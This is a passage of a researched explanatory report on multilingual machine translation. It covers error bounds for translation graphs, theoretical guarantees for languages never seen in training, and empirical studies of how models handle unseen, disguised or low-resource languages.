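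|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Every pair | 45 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | Star | 9 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 10 | Chain | 9 | 9 | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| 100 | Every pair | 4,950 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | Star | 99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 100 | Chain | 99 | 99 | 1.98 | 196 |

Points on a circle of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so a squared error cannot exceed 4. For a chain of 100 languages, the corrected bound is no lower than this maximum, so it does not limit the error any further.

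More text per pair can offset a longer path, but the amount needed grows as m⁴. This is because η must shrink in proportion to 1/m² to keep the final error fixed, and the amount of text grows as 1/η². Ignoring the slowly changing logarithm, each pair in a ten-language chain needs about 410 times as much text as each pair in a star, whereas the paper's formula gives about 20 times. For 100 languages the ratio is six million, compared with 2,450 under the paper's formula. These ratios come from worst-case guarantees and don't predict how much text a real system would need. They do strengthen the November summary's advice to avoid long paths and its suggestion of a star with a high-resource language at the centre.

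A star connects all its outer languages in the same way, but some pairs matter more than others. Adding text translated directly between two languages in an important pair shortens their path to a single edge and lowers their bound from 0.08 to 0.02, without changing the guarantee for other pairs.

### Which languages fit the assumptions?

Zhao and colleagues require the class of encoders to be a group, meaning that it contains the inverse of every encoder in it, the result of applying any two in turn, and the identity map, which leaves everything unchanged. They also require that no encoder produce a vector longer than some limit M. These conditions conflict if the encoders are one-to-one maps of the whole space onto itself, because such a map produces vectors of every length. Restricting the theorem to a bounded set of sentence vectors removes the conflict. The paper's appendix in effect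 does this by applying the limit M to the identity map, which limits the length of every sentence vector. The restriction loses little, because the vectors in real systems are bounded.

The shared stretching limit ρ causes more trouble because it excludes the paper's own example, the group of all invertible matrices. If a group contains a map that doubles all lengths, it also contains every repetition of that map. Ten repetitions multiply lengths by 1,024, and further repetitions eventually exceed any fixed ρ. In suitable coordinates, any group of linear maps with a common ρ consists only of rotations and reflections.

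Early work on word vectors made nearly the same assumption, so it isn't absurd as a first approximation, but it is a strong claim about languages. It rules out the relation between language A and the stretched version of B in the cats-and-dogs example, where one axis shrank by half and the other tripled.

The argument along a path needs only a limit on how much the learned encoders and decoders stretch distances, so their class doesn't have to be a group. For example, the class could be all matrices that stretch no direction by more than a factor of 2 and shrink none by more than half. For this class, ρ = 2 and the corrected bound is 32m²η. If the class is a group, an encoder followed by a decoder is also a member, so it stretches distances by at most ρ instead of ρ², which improves the bound to 2ρ²m²η.

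The assumption of perfect invertibility is harder to drop. French distinguishes *tu* from *vous*, and Spanish distinguishes *tú* from *usted*, while English has "you" for all four. If the only parallel text is French–English and English–Spanish, a system that translates *tu* as *usted* may fit that text just as well as one that translates it as *tú*, so the correct choice is not identifiable from the data. More text of the same kind would not help, but some French–Spanish text would. The paper's extension to randomised encoders and decoders can account for several wordings of one meaning, but it cannot restore a distinction that the central language leaves out. The best central language is therefore one that preserves the distinctions the others make, which may not be the language with the most parallel text.

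The common distribution of meanings cancels the lower bound, and the path argument also depends on it. The argument treats the correct English translation of a random Portuguese sentence as a typical sentence from the English–Spanish corpus. This fails if the Portuguese–English text is scripture and the English–Spanish text is news. The English–Spanish map must then translate scripture, and we can infer little about how well it will do so from its low error on news. Mismatched content can therefore spoil translation between unseen pairs even when nobody tries to make the languages indistinguishable.

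Finally, a vector close to the correct one may still represent the wrong sentence. Suppose the vectors of any two different sentences are at least 1 apart, and the system outputs the sentence whose vector is nearest to the one it computed. It can make a mistake only when the computed vector is at least ½ away from the correct one. By Markov's inequality, the share of sentences for which this happens is at most four times the average squared distance. The star's bound of 0.08 on that average therefore allows up to 32% of sentences to be wrong. Guaranteeing at most 1% would require a bound of 0.0025.

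### How real systems handle unseen pairs

The theorem predicts that translating directly between an unseen pair of languages will give exactly the same result as translating through the central language (pivoting), because the middle encoder and decoder cancel. Results from Google's 2016 system were far from this prediction.

Johnson and colleagues compared direct translation from Portuguese to Spanish with pivoting through English. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the short word sequences it shares with a human reference. Pivoting with two separate systems scored 30.9. A single model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish scored 21.6 when it translated directly. Training a model on both pairs in both directions raised the direct score to 24.8. For Spanish to Japanese, which are much less similar, direct translation scored about 9 and pivoting scored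 18.

The cancellation fails because the system's shared decoder is not the inverse of its shared encoder. In the model with one direction per pair, the decoder had learned to write Spanish only from the vectors of English sentences. The model's training did not require a Portuguese sentence to have the same vectors as its English translation. The theorem assumes this shared code, which the real system has to develop as a by-product of learning to translate.

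A small amount of direct text makes up much of the shortfall. After further training on some Portuguese–Spanish sentences, the model that had learned both directions scored 31.8, slightly higher than pivoting.

### Output in the wrong language

Models sometimes translate unseen pairs into the wrong language. Suppose a model trains on a star with English at the centre. Whenever its input is Portuguese, German or Hindi, the correct output is English. The model can fit all this data with the rule "if the input is not English, write English", and ignore the token that names the target language. It then writes English when asked to translate Portuguese into Spanish. This failure has no counterpart in the theorem, which assumes a separate decoder for each language.

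Zhang, Williams and colleagues call this "off-target translation" in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (2020). They trained models on 100 languages, with English in every pair, so the graph is a star with the minimum of 99 edges. They found that output in the wrong language was a major cause of poor results on unseen pairs. To create training data for those pairs, they had the model translate sentences into randomly chosen languages during training, then learn to translate its output back. This raised scores on unseen pairs by about 10 BLEU points, close to the level of pivoting.

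The result qualifies the claim that K − 1 pairs are enough. Those 99 pairs supplied all the human translations, but the model still needed training on other pairs, using text it generated.

### Making the shared code explicit

In *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) concluded that models that merely share their parameters across languages fail on unseen pairs because the encoder does not represent different languages in the same way. They added a second training goal that pushes the encoder towards invariance. One version uses a discriminator to match the languages' overall distributions, and another pulls the average vectors of a sentence and its translation together. In tests where the model was trained to translate between English and French and between English and German, direct translation between French and German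 became as good as translating through English, with no loss on the trained pairs.

This gain is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which implies unavoidable errors only when the corpora differ in content. The experiment shows that the representations in real systems can be too language-specific as well as too invariant.

Al-Shedivat and Parikh (2019), in *Consistency by Agreement in Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation*, applied the training constraint to outputs instead of vectors. Given an English sentence and its French translation, the model translates both into a third language, say Spanish, and training rewards it when the two results agree. The English–French text therefore also helps train the model to translate French into Spanish. This often gained 2 to 3 BLEU points on unseen pairs, again without harming the trained ones. In the theorem, this agreement is automatic because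 the encoders of a correctly translated pair give both sentences the same meaning vector.

### Adding edges, and models without a clear graph

Developers can also collect more pairs. Fan, Bhosale and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation*, built a model for 100 languages using text mined from the web. They sorted the languages into 14 groups and looked for parallel text between languages in the same group. They connected the groups through a few "bridge" languages in each, usually ones with plenty of text. The resulting graph has far more edges than a star but far fewer than 4,950. Their model scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than models trained around English when translating directly between non-English languages.

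The theorem explains part of this gain, since extra edges shorten paths. It is less useful for deciding which sentences to collect. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, examined what predicts whether two source languages end up with similar representations in a multilingual translation model. The most important factor was how many sentences their corpora had in common. This overlap brings the data closer to the theorem's assumption of common content, and gives the model the same target sentence from two different sources. Stap then added a training goal that makes the representations of the overlapping sentences more similar, which substantially improved translation for languages with little text.

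With large language models, it is no longer clear which language pairs are edges in the graph, because the models pick up some ability to translate from stray parallel text in their pretraining data. A pair that is absent from fine-tuning may therefore not be unseen. Stap fine-tuned models on increasingly diverse sets of languages and tested them on 132 translation directions, some of which were included in the fine-tuning. The models with the most diverse fine-tuning did best throughout, even on the pairs that more specialised models had been trained on, though the benefit may level off beyond a certain diversity.

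The path theorem cannot explain why fine-tuning on other languages improved translation for pairs that already had direct text. In its bound, extra edges help a pair only by providing a shorter path, and a pair with direct text already has the shortest path possible. In the idealised model, a translator needs at least K − 1 pairs to connect K languages, but the experiments give good reason to train on more whenever the text exists.

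## What can theory promise for a language never seen in training?

On a translation graph, an unseen language is a point with no edges, so the theorem about paths through intermediate languages gives no bound for it. The training error does not depend on its encoder, so the learner could choose any encoder for it and fit the data equally well. A better proof would not help, because every method amounts to guessing unless something links the new language to the known ones. Theorists can offer a guarantee only by assuming such a link.

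### One word in n

Suppose the new language has n words for n known meanings, one word per meaning, and every possible dictionary is equally likely. A learner trained on any amount of text in other languages, but none in this one, sees a word and has to name its meaning. Whichever meaning it names is correct in exactly 1/n of the possible dictionaries, so the guess is right with probability 1/n. This holds for every word, so the expected accuracy is 1/n however common each word is. A learner tested once on each of 10,000 words would get one right on average.

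The argument doesn't depend on the number of training languages or the quality of the encoder. Even a perfectly language-invariant encoder could map nearly every word to the wrong meaning, as in the mirrored layout of cats and dogs.

This limit does not apply to real languages when some dictionaries are more likely than others, or when the learner has text or labelled examples. For example, a clue that narrows each word to g equally likely meanings raises expected accuracy to 1/g.

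### Treating languages as a random sample

Pollsters can draw conclusions about voters they never asked because they sample at random from the same population. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, applied this reasoning to learning problems, or "tasks", drawn at random from a common "environment". Baxter's examples include recognising faces and handwritten characters, but a task could also be finding people's names in one language's text. The learner trains on several tasks and chooses a restricted set of rules, such as all those that combine one particular encoder with any possible readout. Baxter proved that if this set contains good rules for enough training tasks, it will probably contain good rules for new tasks from the same environment.

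The theorem guarantees that a good readout exists for a typical new language. Finding it still takes labelled examples in that language, but fewer than learning from scratch would, because the search is confined to the restricted set. The guarantee is also about the average across languages, so if the lowest achievable error averages 5%, it could still be 50% or more for up to a tenth of them.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, derived a tighter bound. Suppose there are K training languages and N labelled examples in each language, including the new one. For many common types of encoder, with probability at least 1 − δ,

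excess error ≤ A/√K + B/√N + √(8 ln(4/δ)/K).

Excess error is the loss beyond the best achievable, on a scale from 0 to 1. The A/√K term is the error from learning the encoder, where A depends on how rich the class of encoders is. The B/√N term is the error from fitting a readout to the new language. The remaining term allows for an unlucky draw of training languages.

More text per training language does not reduce the term for learning the encoder in this bound. Suppose each language consisted of one labelled sentence. Extra copies of that sentence would add no information, so K languages would amount to K examples.

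At 95% confidence, the allowance for an unlucky draw is 0.59 for 100 languages and still 0.07 for 7,000, roughly the number of living languages. Baxter's bound would require at least 130,000 languages to estimate the average error to within 0.1 at the same confidence. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't predict how many languages a real system needs, but they offer little assurance at the scale developers work at.

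Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, point out that random sampling alone cannot justify a rate faster than 1/√K in general. They replace it with explicit conditions on how well the training tasks cover the new one, which let the learner pool all its training examples. Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 numbers, of which only 20 combinations matter for any task. With N_new labelled examples of the new task, the excess error is then roughly proportional to

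20,000/(b·N·K) + 20/N_new,

where b measures how well the training inputs cover the new ones. Learning the new task alone would give 1,000/N_new. With enough training data, the learner therefore needs about a fiftieth as many examples of the new task.

### Variety matters more than number

A good encoder for finding the subject of a sentence might record each noun's position and case ending. English readouts rely on position, while Latin readouts rely on the ending. If every training language is like English, an encoder that discards case endings fits the training data as well as one that keeps them. With the first encoder, a Latin readout lacks the endings it needs, however many English-like languages the learner has seen.

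Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, turn this into a condition called task diversity. For every candidate encoder, measure how much worse it does than the true encoder when each task gets its best readout. The training tasks are diverse if

loss on the worst new task ≤ (average loss on the training tasks)/ν,

apart from a small constant. A large ν means that an encoder cannot be bad for a new task without also being noticeably bad for the training tasks. Their bound, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

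excess error ≤ (1/ν) · √[(C(encoder) + K·C(readout))/(N·K)] + √[C(readout)/N_new],

where C measures how rich a class is.

When readouts are weighted sums of features, ν is proportional to the weight that the training languages give to the most neglected feature or combination of features. In the example, 50 English-like and 50 Latin-like languages give it a weight of ½, while 99 English-like languages and one Latin-like language give it 0.01. With the second mix, the part of the error bound that comes from learning the encoder is 50 times larger. Offsetting that with data alone would take 2,500 times as many examples per language. With 100 English-like languages, ν is zero and there is no guarantee.

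Neither bound covers zero-shot use. With no labelled examples in the new language, N_new is zero and the term for fitting its readout is infinite. The theorems show only that a new language can be learned from fewer labelled examples. The readout term would vanish only if one readout worked for every language, which amounts to assuming that the new language is already aligned with the others.

Languages also fit the remaining assumptions badly. Tripuraneni and colleagues require the inputs of all tasks to have the same distribution. That is reasonable when the tasks are different questions about one pool of photographs, but not when they are in different languages, because English and Finnish share almost no sentences. For linear encoders, Du and colleagues require only that the training inputs vary in every direction in which the new inputs vary. A new script breaks even this condition.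 If no training language uses Georgian letters, the inputs that stand for those letters never change during training, so b is zero and the bound is infinite. One could apply the theorem to language-invariant vectors instead of raw text, but that requires an encoder that already handles Georgian.

Developers mostly choose the languages with the most text rather than sampling at random, so any guarantee would at best extend to other languages chosen in the same way. The languages also aren't independent, because they share ancestors and borrow from their neighbours. If the errors on any two languages have a correlation of 0.1, an average over 100 languages is only about as precise as one over nine independent languages, and adding more would never raise that equivalent above ten. Task diversity is a more realistic basis for a guarantee than random sampling because it doesn't depend on how the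 languages were chosen, but to check it, developers would have to know which features the new language needs.

### Shared words, scripts and grammar

A model trained on Dutch has an advantage on Afrikaans because many Afrikaans words resemble Dutch words with the same meaning. The relabelling argument can be used to calculate the size of this advantage. If the learner can recognise a share s of the n words, and the others could have any of the remaining meanings, its expected accuracy on isolated words is s + 1/n, because guessing among the unfamiliar words gets one right on average. Recognising 6,000 words out of 10,000 gives 60.01%. False friends, such as Spanish *embarazada*, which looks like "embarrassed" but means "pregnant", reduce the figure.

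Whole sentences help more. If the learner recognises every word except the last in "the farmer milked the ___", only a few meanings are plausible for that word. Shared vocabulary can therefore help with unfamiliar words too, but only in context.

Shared grammar helps some tasks far more than others. Suppose word endings or word order reveal that an unfamiliar word is a noun, and half of the 10,000 meanings are nouns. The chance of translating the word correctly only rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. But if the task is to label parts of speech, "noun" is the complete answer. A model could therefore label parts of speech accurately in an unseen language without being able to translate it.

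When a new language shares a script with a pretraining language, the model already has trained vectors for its letters, and the two languages often share names and loanwords too. The shared script does not fix any meanings by itself. Fujinuma, Boyd-Graber and Kann (2022), in *Match the Script, Adapt if Multilingual*, found that sharing a script with a pretraining language best predicted how well small models labelled parts of speech in other languages, ahead of belonging to the same family.

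This is the only assumption considered here that covers strict zero-shot use, where no text in the new language, labelled or unlabelled, is available. It is plausible for a language with close relatives in the training set, but for an isolated language with its own script, it may cover little more than digits and punctuation.

### Using raw text to choose the rule

Some methods need text in the new language but no labels or translations. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, start from a medical problem. Experts have marked a certain type of cell in many past patients' blood samples, and a program has to find the same type in a new patient's sample, where all the measurements may have shifted. The program receives each cell together with the distribution of all the new patient's cells. It can learn from past patients how the rule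 for identifying the cell type changes with the distribution.

Raw text in a new language might show that verbs come last, and the program could then apply what it had learned from other verb-final languages about finding subjects. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the distribution of inputs always determines the correct labelling rule, the best predictor of this kind is as accurate in almost every new domain as the best predictor for that domain alone, even though it never sees the domain's labels.

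This guarantee is zero-shot in that it requires no labels from the new domain, but it again assumes that domains are drawn at random. The practical method approaches the ideal only as the number of training domains and the amount of data in each grow without limit. *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) likewise interprets the result as reason to hope for a small average error once there are enough large training sets. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that earlier work did not establish when the approach works or how to detect its failures.

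Languages can violate the condition. Suppose *ba* means "left" and *bo* means "right" in one language, and the reverse in another. If writers use the two words equally often and in the same contexts, the two languages have identical text. No rule based on the text can be right for both, so average accuracy on these words across the two languages is one half, which is the relabelling limit for n = 2.

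### Translating by plausibility

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and their co-authors ask whether anyone could translate a language without parallel text, even if its speakers discuss different things from us. Their motivating case is sperm whales. They illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. The learner also has English sentences about which sea animals eat which, including "sharks eat sharks", "sharks eat salmon" and "salmon eat herring". *Bwytaodd* occurs in every Welsh sentence, as "eat" does in English, suggesting that they match. Only *siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it probably means "shark". *Eog* appears with *siarc*, so it is then "salmon", which leaves "herring" for *bennog*.

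In the general theory, the learner has a list of R candidate translators, one of which is correct. Each is one-to-one, so no two source texts get the same translation. The learner also has a model that scores how plausible any English text is, and it picks the translator whose outputs are most plausible overall. A translator that makes a consistent mistake tends to produce implausible text. For example, one that always renders "reef" as "ocean basin" will eventually produce a passage about sea turtles in an ocean basin. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, assigned such a passage a probability about a thousand times lower than that of the correct version.

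To turn this into a bound, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that a random share α of all possible texts is nonsense, which neither language's speakers would produce. Each wrong translation then has a chance α of being nonsense. A translator that is wrong on a share e of N texts avoids producing any nonsense with probability of at most about exp(−αeN). Among R candidates, none with an error much above ln(R)/(αN) is likely to survive. The full bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

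error ≤ (6/α) · max(1/N, 16/S) · ln(6R/δ),

where S is the number of texts in the language before removing nonsense. A language with few possible texts offers few chances to catch a bad translator, however long one listens. For some families of translators, they also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

There are 10,000! candidates for the 10,000-word dictionary, and the logarithm of that number is about 82,000. If 10% of texts are nonsense, guaranteeing at most 10% error with 99% confidence takes about 49 million texts, and the language must have at least 790 million possible texts. With translations, the standard bound requires about 820,000 examples. A learner without translations needs about 60 times as many texts, but with no text at all it would get just one word right.

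This method requires only that the correct translations be plausible English. Unlike methods that match whole distributions, it does not require the two languages to cover the same topics, so whale communication, for example, would not have to include topics such as smartphones.

In a second model, based on facts such as which animal eats which, some errors persist however much text there is. If two animals have the same predators and the same prey, the text cannot determine which name translates to which. More facts about each animal leave fewer such ambiguities, so richer languages are easier to translate. Simulations with about ten animals support this trend. However, the theorem gives only a weak numerical guarantee. Even with 10,000 animals and almost complete agreement between the two languages' facts, its upper bound on the error never falls below about 40%.

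The theory covers zero-shot use in a practical sense, since an accurate translator into English would make every English skill available for the new language. But its assumptions are demanding. For example, it assumes that nonsense is random, but a translator that swaps "Monday" and "Tuesday" throughout would rarely produce an implausible sentence. The bounds also ignore computing time, and finding the best of 10,000! possible dictionaries could be infeasible.

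Scarce text is another obstacle. For many languages, the Bible is one of the few long texts available. The example has 49 million texts, about 1,600 times as many as the Bible's roughly 31,000 verses. Fujinuma and colleagues note that some spoken languages, dialects and extinct languages don't have enough text even to adapt an existing model.

Success would also be hard to recognise. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Fluent output is therefore weak evidence of a correct translation, and users would still want some human translations to check it against.

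## How well do models handle languages they were not trained on?

The Bible has been translated into well over a thousand languages, so researchers can use it to test models even on languages with almost no other text. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, used these translations to test a sentence encoder from Meta on 1,560 languages, many of which they had deliberately left out of training. Training on more languages improved results on the excluded languages, but mainly on those with related languages in the training set.

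### With no text in the new language

The team built the encoder from Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, and first trained it on 200 languages. They then trained a second version on new languages, so that it gives each sentence nearly the same vector as the first version gives the sentence's translation. For a typical new language, the parallel text was about 7,000 Bible verses, each paired with translations in five major languages.

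Their main measure, xsim, is the percentage of verses matched to the wrong translation. For each verse in the new language, a program picks the English verse in the test set whose vector points in the most similar direction. If we match B's sentences to A's this way in the cats-and-dogs example, the error is 0% for the shifted and stretched layouts, 50% for the scrambled one and 100% for the mirrored one. xsim therefore depends on alignment rather than language-invariance.

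Janeiro and colleagues sorted 2,416 languages into seven groups, from A, with the most parallel text, to G, with the least, and trained encoders on progressively more groups. The error on group G fell from about 60% to 40% as they added other groups, before they trained on any languages in G. Choosing at random among the 479 test verses would give an error of 99.8%, so even a 60% error shows considerable transfer.

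Another experiment added languages to the training set by family, starting with Indo-European and then adding groups of about 30 families at a time. Every language left out therefore belonged to a family absent from the training set, and expanding the set lowered the error by only 2 to 5 points.

The amount of data cannot explain this contrast. In the first experiment, groups B to F add 1,500 languages and 142 million sentence pairs to group A. In the family experiment, groups B to E add 1,561 languages and 662 million pairs, yet the languages still left out of training gained far less. This fits the theoretical condition of task diversity, which says that extra languages help only if they have the features needed for the new language. But related languages also tend to share scripts, regions and loanwords, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these from the effect of common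 descent.

Testing on Bible verses may also make the encoder look better than it is. Translators usually keep names such as Nicodemus and Galilee recognisable, and with only 479 candidate verses, a rare name can be enough to identify the right one. An encoder could match many verses this way while capturing little else of their meaning.

Text in the language itself makes a much bigger difference than text in other languages. Averaged over all 1,560 languages, the error was 59.4% for the 200-language encoder and 3.9% for the final encoder, after training on the new languages. Janeiro and colleagues examined which properties of 1,420 new languages predicted their results. For xsim, the amount of text in the language mattered most, and the amount in related languages mattered about two thirds as much. For translation into English, text in related languages mattered slightly more than text in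 the language itself. The strongest predictor for translation was how many tokens the encoder needs for the language's words, since words cut into many small pieces are harder to handle.

Training on a related language helps some untrained languages more than others. In one test, researchers trained a speech encoder without ten languages, chosen because they sound similar to languages that stayed in the training data, and then translated speech in those ten into English. Asturian, a close relative of Spanish, scored 27.1, almost as high as the 29.4 it reached with training. Afrikaans scored three quarters of what it reached with training. But Maltese scored 7.2 instead of 34.4, and Javanese 4.4 instead of 24.7.

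Earlier work had suggested that pretraining on a few languages might be enough for a model to handle unseen ones. In 2022, Fujinuma and colleagues pretrained small models on one to ten languages, with about 200 megabytes of text in each. They fine-tuned the models on English and had them label parts of speech in 17 unseen languages. Average accuracy rose up to six pretraining languages and then levelled off. The largest gains came from adding a related language. Adding Russian raised accuracy on Bulgarian by 31%, and adding Hindi raised it on Marathi by 9%. When all the pretraining languages were Germanic, adding more of them had little effect on accuracy for most languages outside the Germanic, Romance and Uralic families.

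The plateau at six languages is not a general limit, though. Ten languages cannot include a relative of every other language. Every model also trained for the same number of steps, so each added language left less training for the others. The plateau applied only when the models received no text in the new language. After further pretraining on a Bible translation in that language, extra languages often kept helping, including some from other families. For example, adding Turkish then improved accuracy on Farsi by 9.8%.

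### One alphabet for every language

A related language in the training data is less useful if it has a different script. Hindi and Urdu speakers can understand each other, and both call a book *kitaab*, but the two written forms of the word share no letters.

In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on the same text from eight languages in three forms: native script, Latin letters (romanised) and the International Phonetic Alphabet (phonemic). They tested the models on four other languages. Arabic and French share a script with at least one of the eight, while Bengali and Greek do not. The table gives scores, from 0 to 100, for recognising what a user is asking for, using the largest models, none of which had any training on the four languages.

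| Form of the text | Arabic | Bengali | Greek | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native script | 16 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 17 |
| Phonemic | 13 | 26 | 19 | 21 | 20 |
| Romanised | 13 | 31 | 19 | 44 | 27 |

Romanising helped most with Bengali, whose letters were new to the native-script model. The gain for French is more surprising, since romanising French only removes its accents. It probably arises because all eight pretraining languages help to train the romanised model's vectors for Latin letter sequences, whereas only English, Spanish and Polish do so in the native-script model. The native-script model did slightly better only on Arabic, presumably because it had already learned the script from Urdu.

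After fine-tuning on labelled examples in each new language, the romanised model scored highest on all four. It averaged 70, compared with 68 for the phonemic model and 61 for the native-script one. When Zhang and colleagues romanised the text only at the fine-tuning stage, the native-script model's average fell to 57.

The phonemic form may have done worse partly because the software that converts spelling to sounds is unreliable for some languages. Most users would want to read the output in their own script, but romanising discards information, so a program cannot always restore the original spelling. The largest of these models has only about a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues did not test Chinese or any other language whose characters stand for words or parts of words.

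### With a grammar and examples in the prompt

Users can also put material about a new language into a large language model's prompt, without changing the model. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trace this approach to Tanzer and colleagues, who had models translate Kalamang, a Papuan language, using a linguist's grammar book. Aycock and colleagues later found that models relied on the book's translated example sentences and made little use of its explanations.

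Šnajdr and colleagues trained two small models, with three and four billion parameters, to make better use of reference material when translating. Each prompt contained a sentence to translate, two dictionary entries per word, up to five translated examples and, where available, two passages from a grammar. The model produced several translations, and a program scored each with chrF, which measures how many short letter sequences a translation shares with a human one. Reinforcement learning then made the above-average translations more likely. For comparison, the team fine-tuned other copies of the models to imitate the human translations.

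Imitation worked better than reinforcement learning on languages in the training set. With the larger model, imitation scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 when translating four varieties of Romansh into German, compared with 0.52 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning worked better for translation from English into five languages outside the training set (Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin). It scored 0.27 on average, compared with 0.18 for the original model and 0.09 for imitation, so imitation had made the model worse at using material about a new language. Without that material, the reinforcement-learning model scored only 0.12, which suggests that it had learned to use the material rather than learned the languages themselves.

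One Kalamang sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." When both models were given the full material, the model trained with reinforcement learning translated it as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold", and the model trained by imitation translated it as "Rustam wants to wash his hands".

The team also trained and tested models with one kind of material missing at a time. For English into Kalamang, the score was 0.35 with all the material, 0.26 without the dictionary, 0.27 without the examples and 0.33 without the grammar. This supports Aycock and colleagues but does not show that grammars are useless. Each prompt contained only two excerpts from the grammar, which a program chose because their wording overlapped with the rest of the prompt. A small model may also be unable to apply the right rule even when given it.

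### Languages in disguise

Wolof and Guarani have text on the web, so "unseen" in that experiment means only that the extra training left them out. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by inventing languages. They take a well-resourced language such as German and use a fixed table to replace each letter with another, vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants. The new language keeps German grammar and idioms, but its words look unfamiliar. Since the table works in both directions, they can turn a model's output back into German and assess it with tools that do not exist for rare languages.

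With five vowels and 21 consonants, there are 5! × 21!, or about 6 × 10²¹, substitution tables that map vowels to vowels and consonants to consonants. The models Bafna and colleagues tested could not undo the substitution even with step-by-step instructions, and their translations were close to worthless without supporting material. But the cipher keeps word frequencies and word order intact, so a good code-breaker with enough text could solve it. The study mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and stronger models would need to be tested separately.

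Researchers disguised ten languages and gave the model progressively more help: dictionary entries, then translated examples, the base forms of words, grammatical notes on each word, and a short description of the syntax. Translation into English improved as the model received more help, but translation from English into the disguised languages did not. By measures that compare meaning, translation from English was hardly better than replacing each word with its dictionary entry.

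It makes sense that translating into English is easier. A model that can interpret most of the words can arrange them into sensible English because it already writes the language well. To translate from English, it has to produce unfamiliar endings and word order, and choose the right sense of each word. For example, it translated "firm famous for sausage" into disguised French that decodes to *ferme célébrité pour saucisse*, or "farm celebrity for sausage".

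Even the improved translations were mostly unusable. An automatic judge that subtracts points for errors gave its worst possible score to 88% of the translations into English and 99% of those from English. On multiple-choice questions in the disguised languages, the model did best when it first translated them into English, but it still scored far lower than on the undisguised originals.

In a further experiment, a nearly complete dictionary that included inflected forms raised the score for German into English by more than ten points out of 100. Another experiment found that a related language was useful as an intermediate step when translating out of English. For example, Bafna and colleagues translated English into ordinary Hindi, then had the model translate the Hindi into disguised Marathi. Overall scores rose only slightly, but human reviewers clearly preferred the word order. This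 again suggests that parallel text with a closely related language may be more useful than parallel text with English.

Disguising a language removes the recognisable words that a real unseen language often shares with its relatives. Tests on disguised languages therefore measure what a model can learn from the prompt alone, and they probably understate how well it could handle, say, an undocumented Romance dialect.

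### With only traces in the training data

Many small languages appear in pretraining data but are not properly covered. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) compared six families of models across 101 languages. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

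They divided the languages into tiers by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table averages the results of the largest model from each family, before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions.

| Tokens in the web archive | Languages | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
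| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

A model would score 65.3% if it answered 31% of the pairs correctly and chose at random on the rest. The equivalent share for the top tier is 96%. Results within the lowest tier vary widely, and before post-training even the largest models scored no better than chance on eight to ten of the 101 languages.

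These figures may somewhat understate the models' ability. Scores rose, especially for languages with little text, when Chen and Jumelet put before each test sentence a short sentence in the same language that named the language. But the test covers only agreement, mostly between subjects and verbs, and a model can get agreement right in a language it cannot translate.

### Why it is hard to certify that a language is unseen

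None of the developers in that comparison has released its training data, so the tiers are estimates from a public archive. Official lists of supported languages can also omit languages that were in the training data. Llama 3's list has eight, but Meta says that the training text included others. The encoder in *Omnilingual SONAR* starts from a Llama model, so its "unseen" languages had no parallel text in the later training but may have appeared in the original pretraining. The speech encoder likewise starts from a model pretrained on 4.3 million hours of audio in more than 1,500 languages, which probably included some of the ten held-out languages.

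Small amounts of a language are also hard to find in pretraining data. A translated New Testament comes to perhaps a few hundred thousand tokens. Qwen 3, one of the model families that Chen and Jumelet tested, was pretrained on about 36 trillion, so the translation would make up roughly one part in a hundred million. Yet *Omnilingual SONAR* used about the same amount of text, 7,000 or so verses, for a typical new language. A model would learn less from those verses in raw pretraining, because nothing marks them as translations, but the comparison shows that even this little text can matter.

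Language labels are unreliable too. Janeiro and colleagues had to run a program over their Bible corpus to find texts with the wrong language label. Even when the labels are correct, a test language can overlap closely with a training language. Šnajdr and colleagues held out Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, but trained on Tuatschin, which they describe as a dialect of Sursilvan. They reported Sursilvan as "similar" rather than unseen, but readers could not have identified the connection from the language names alone.

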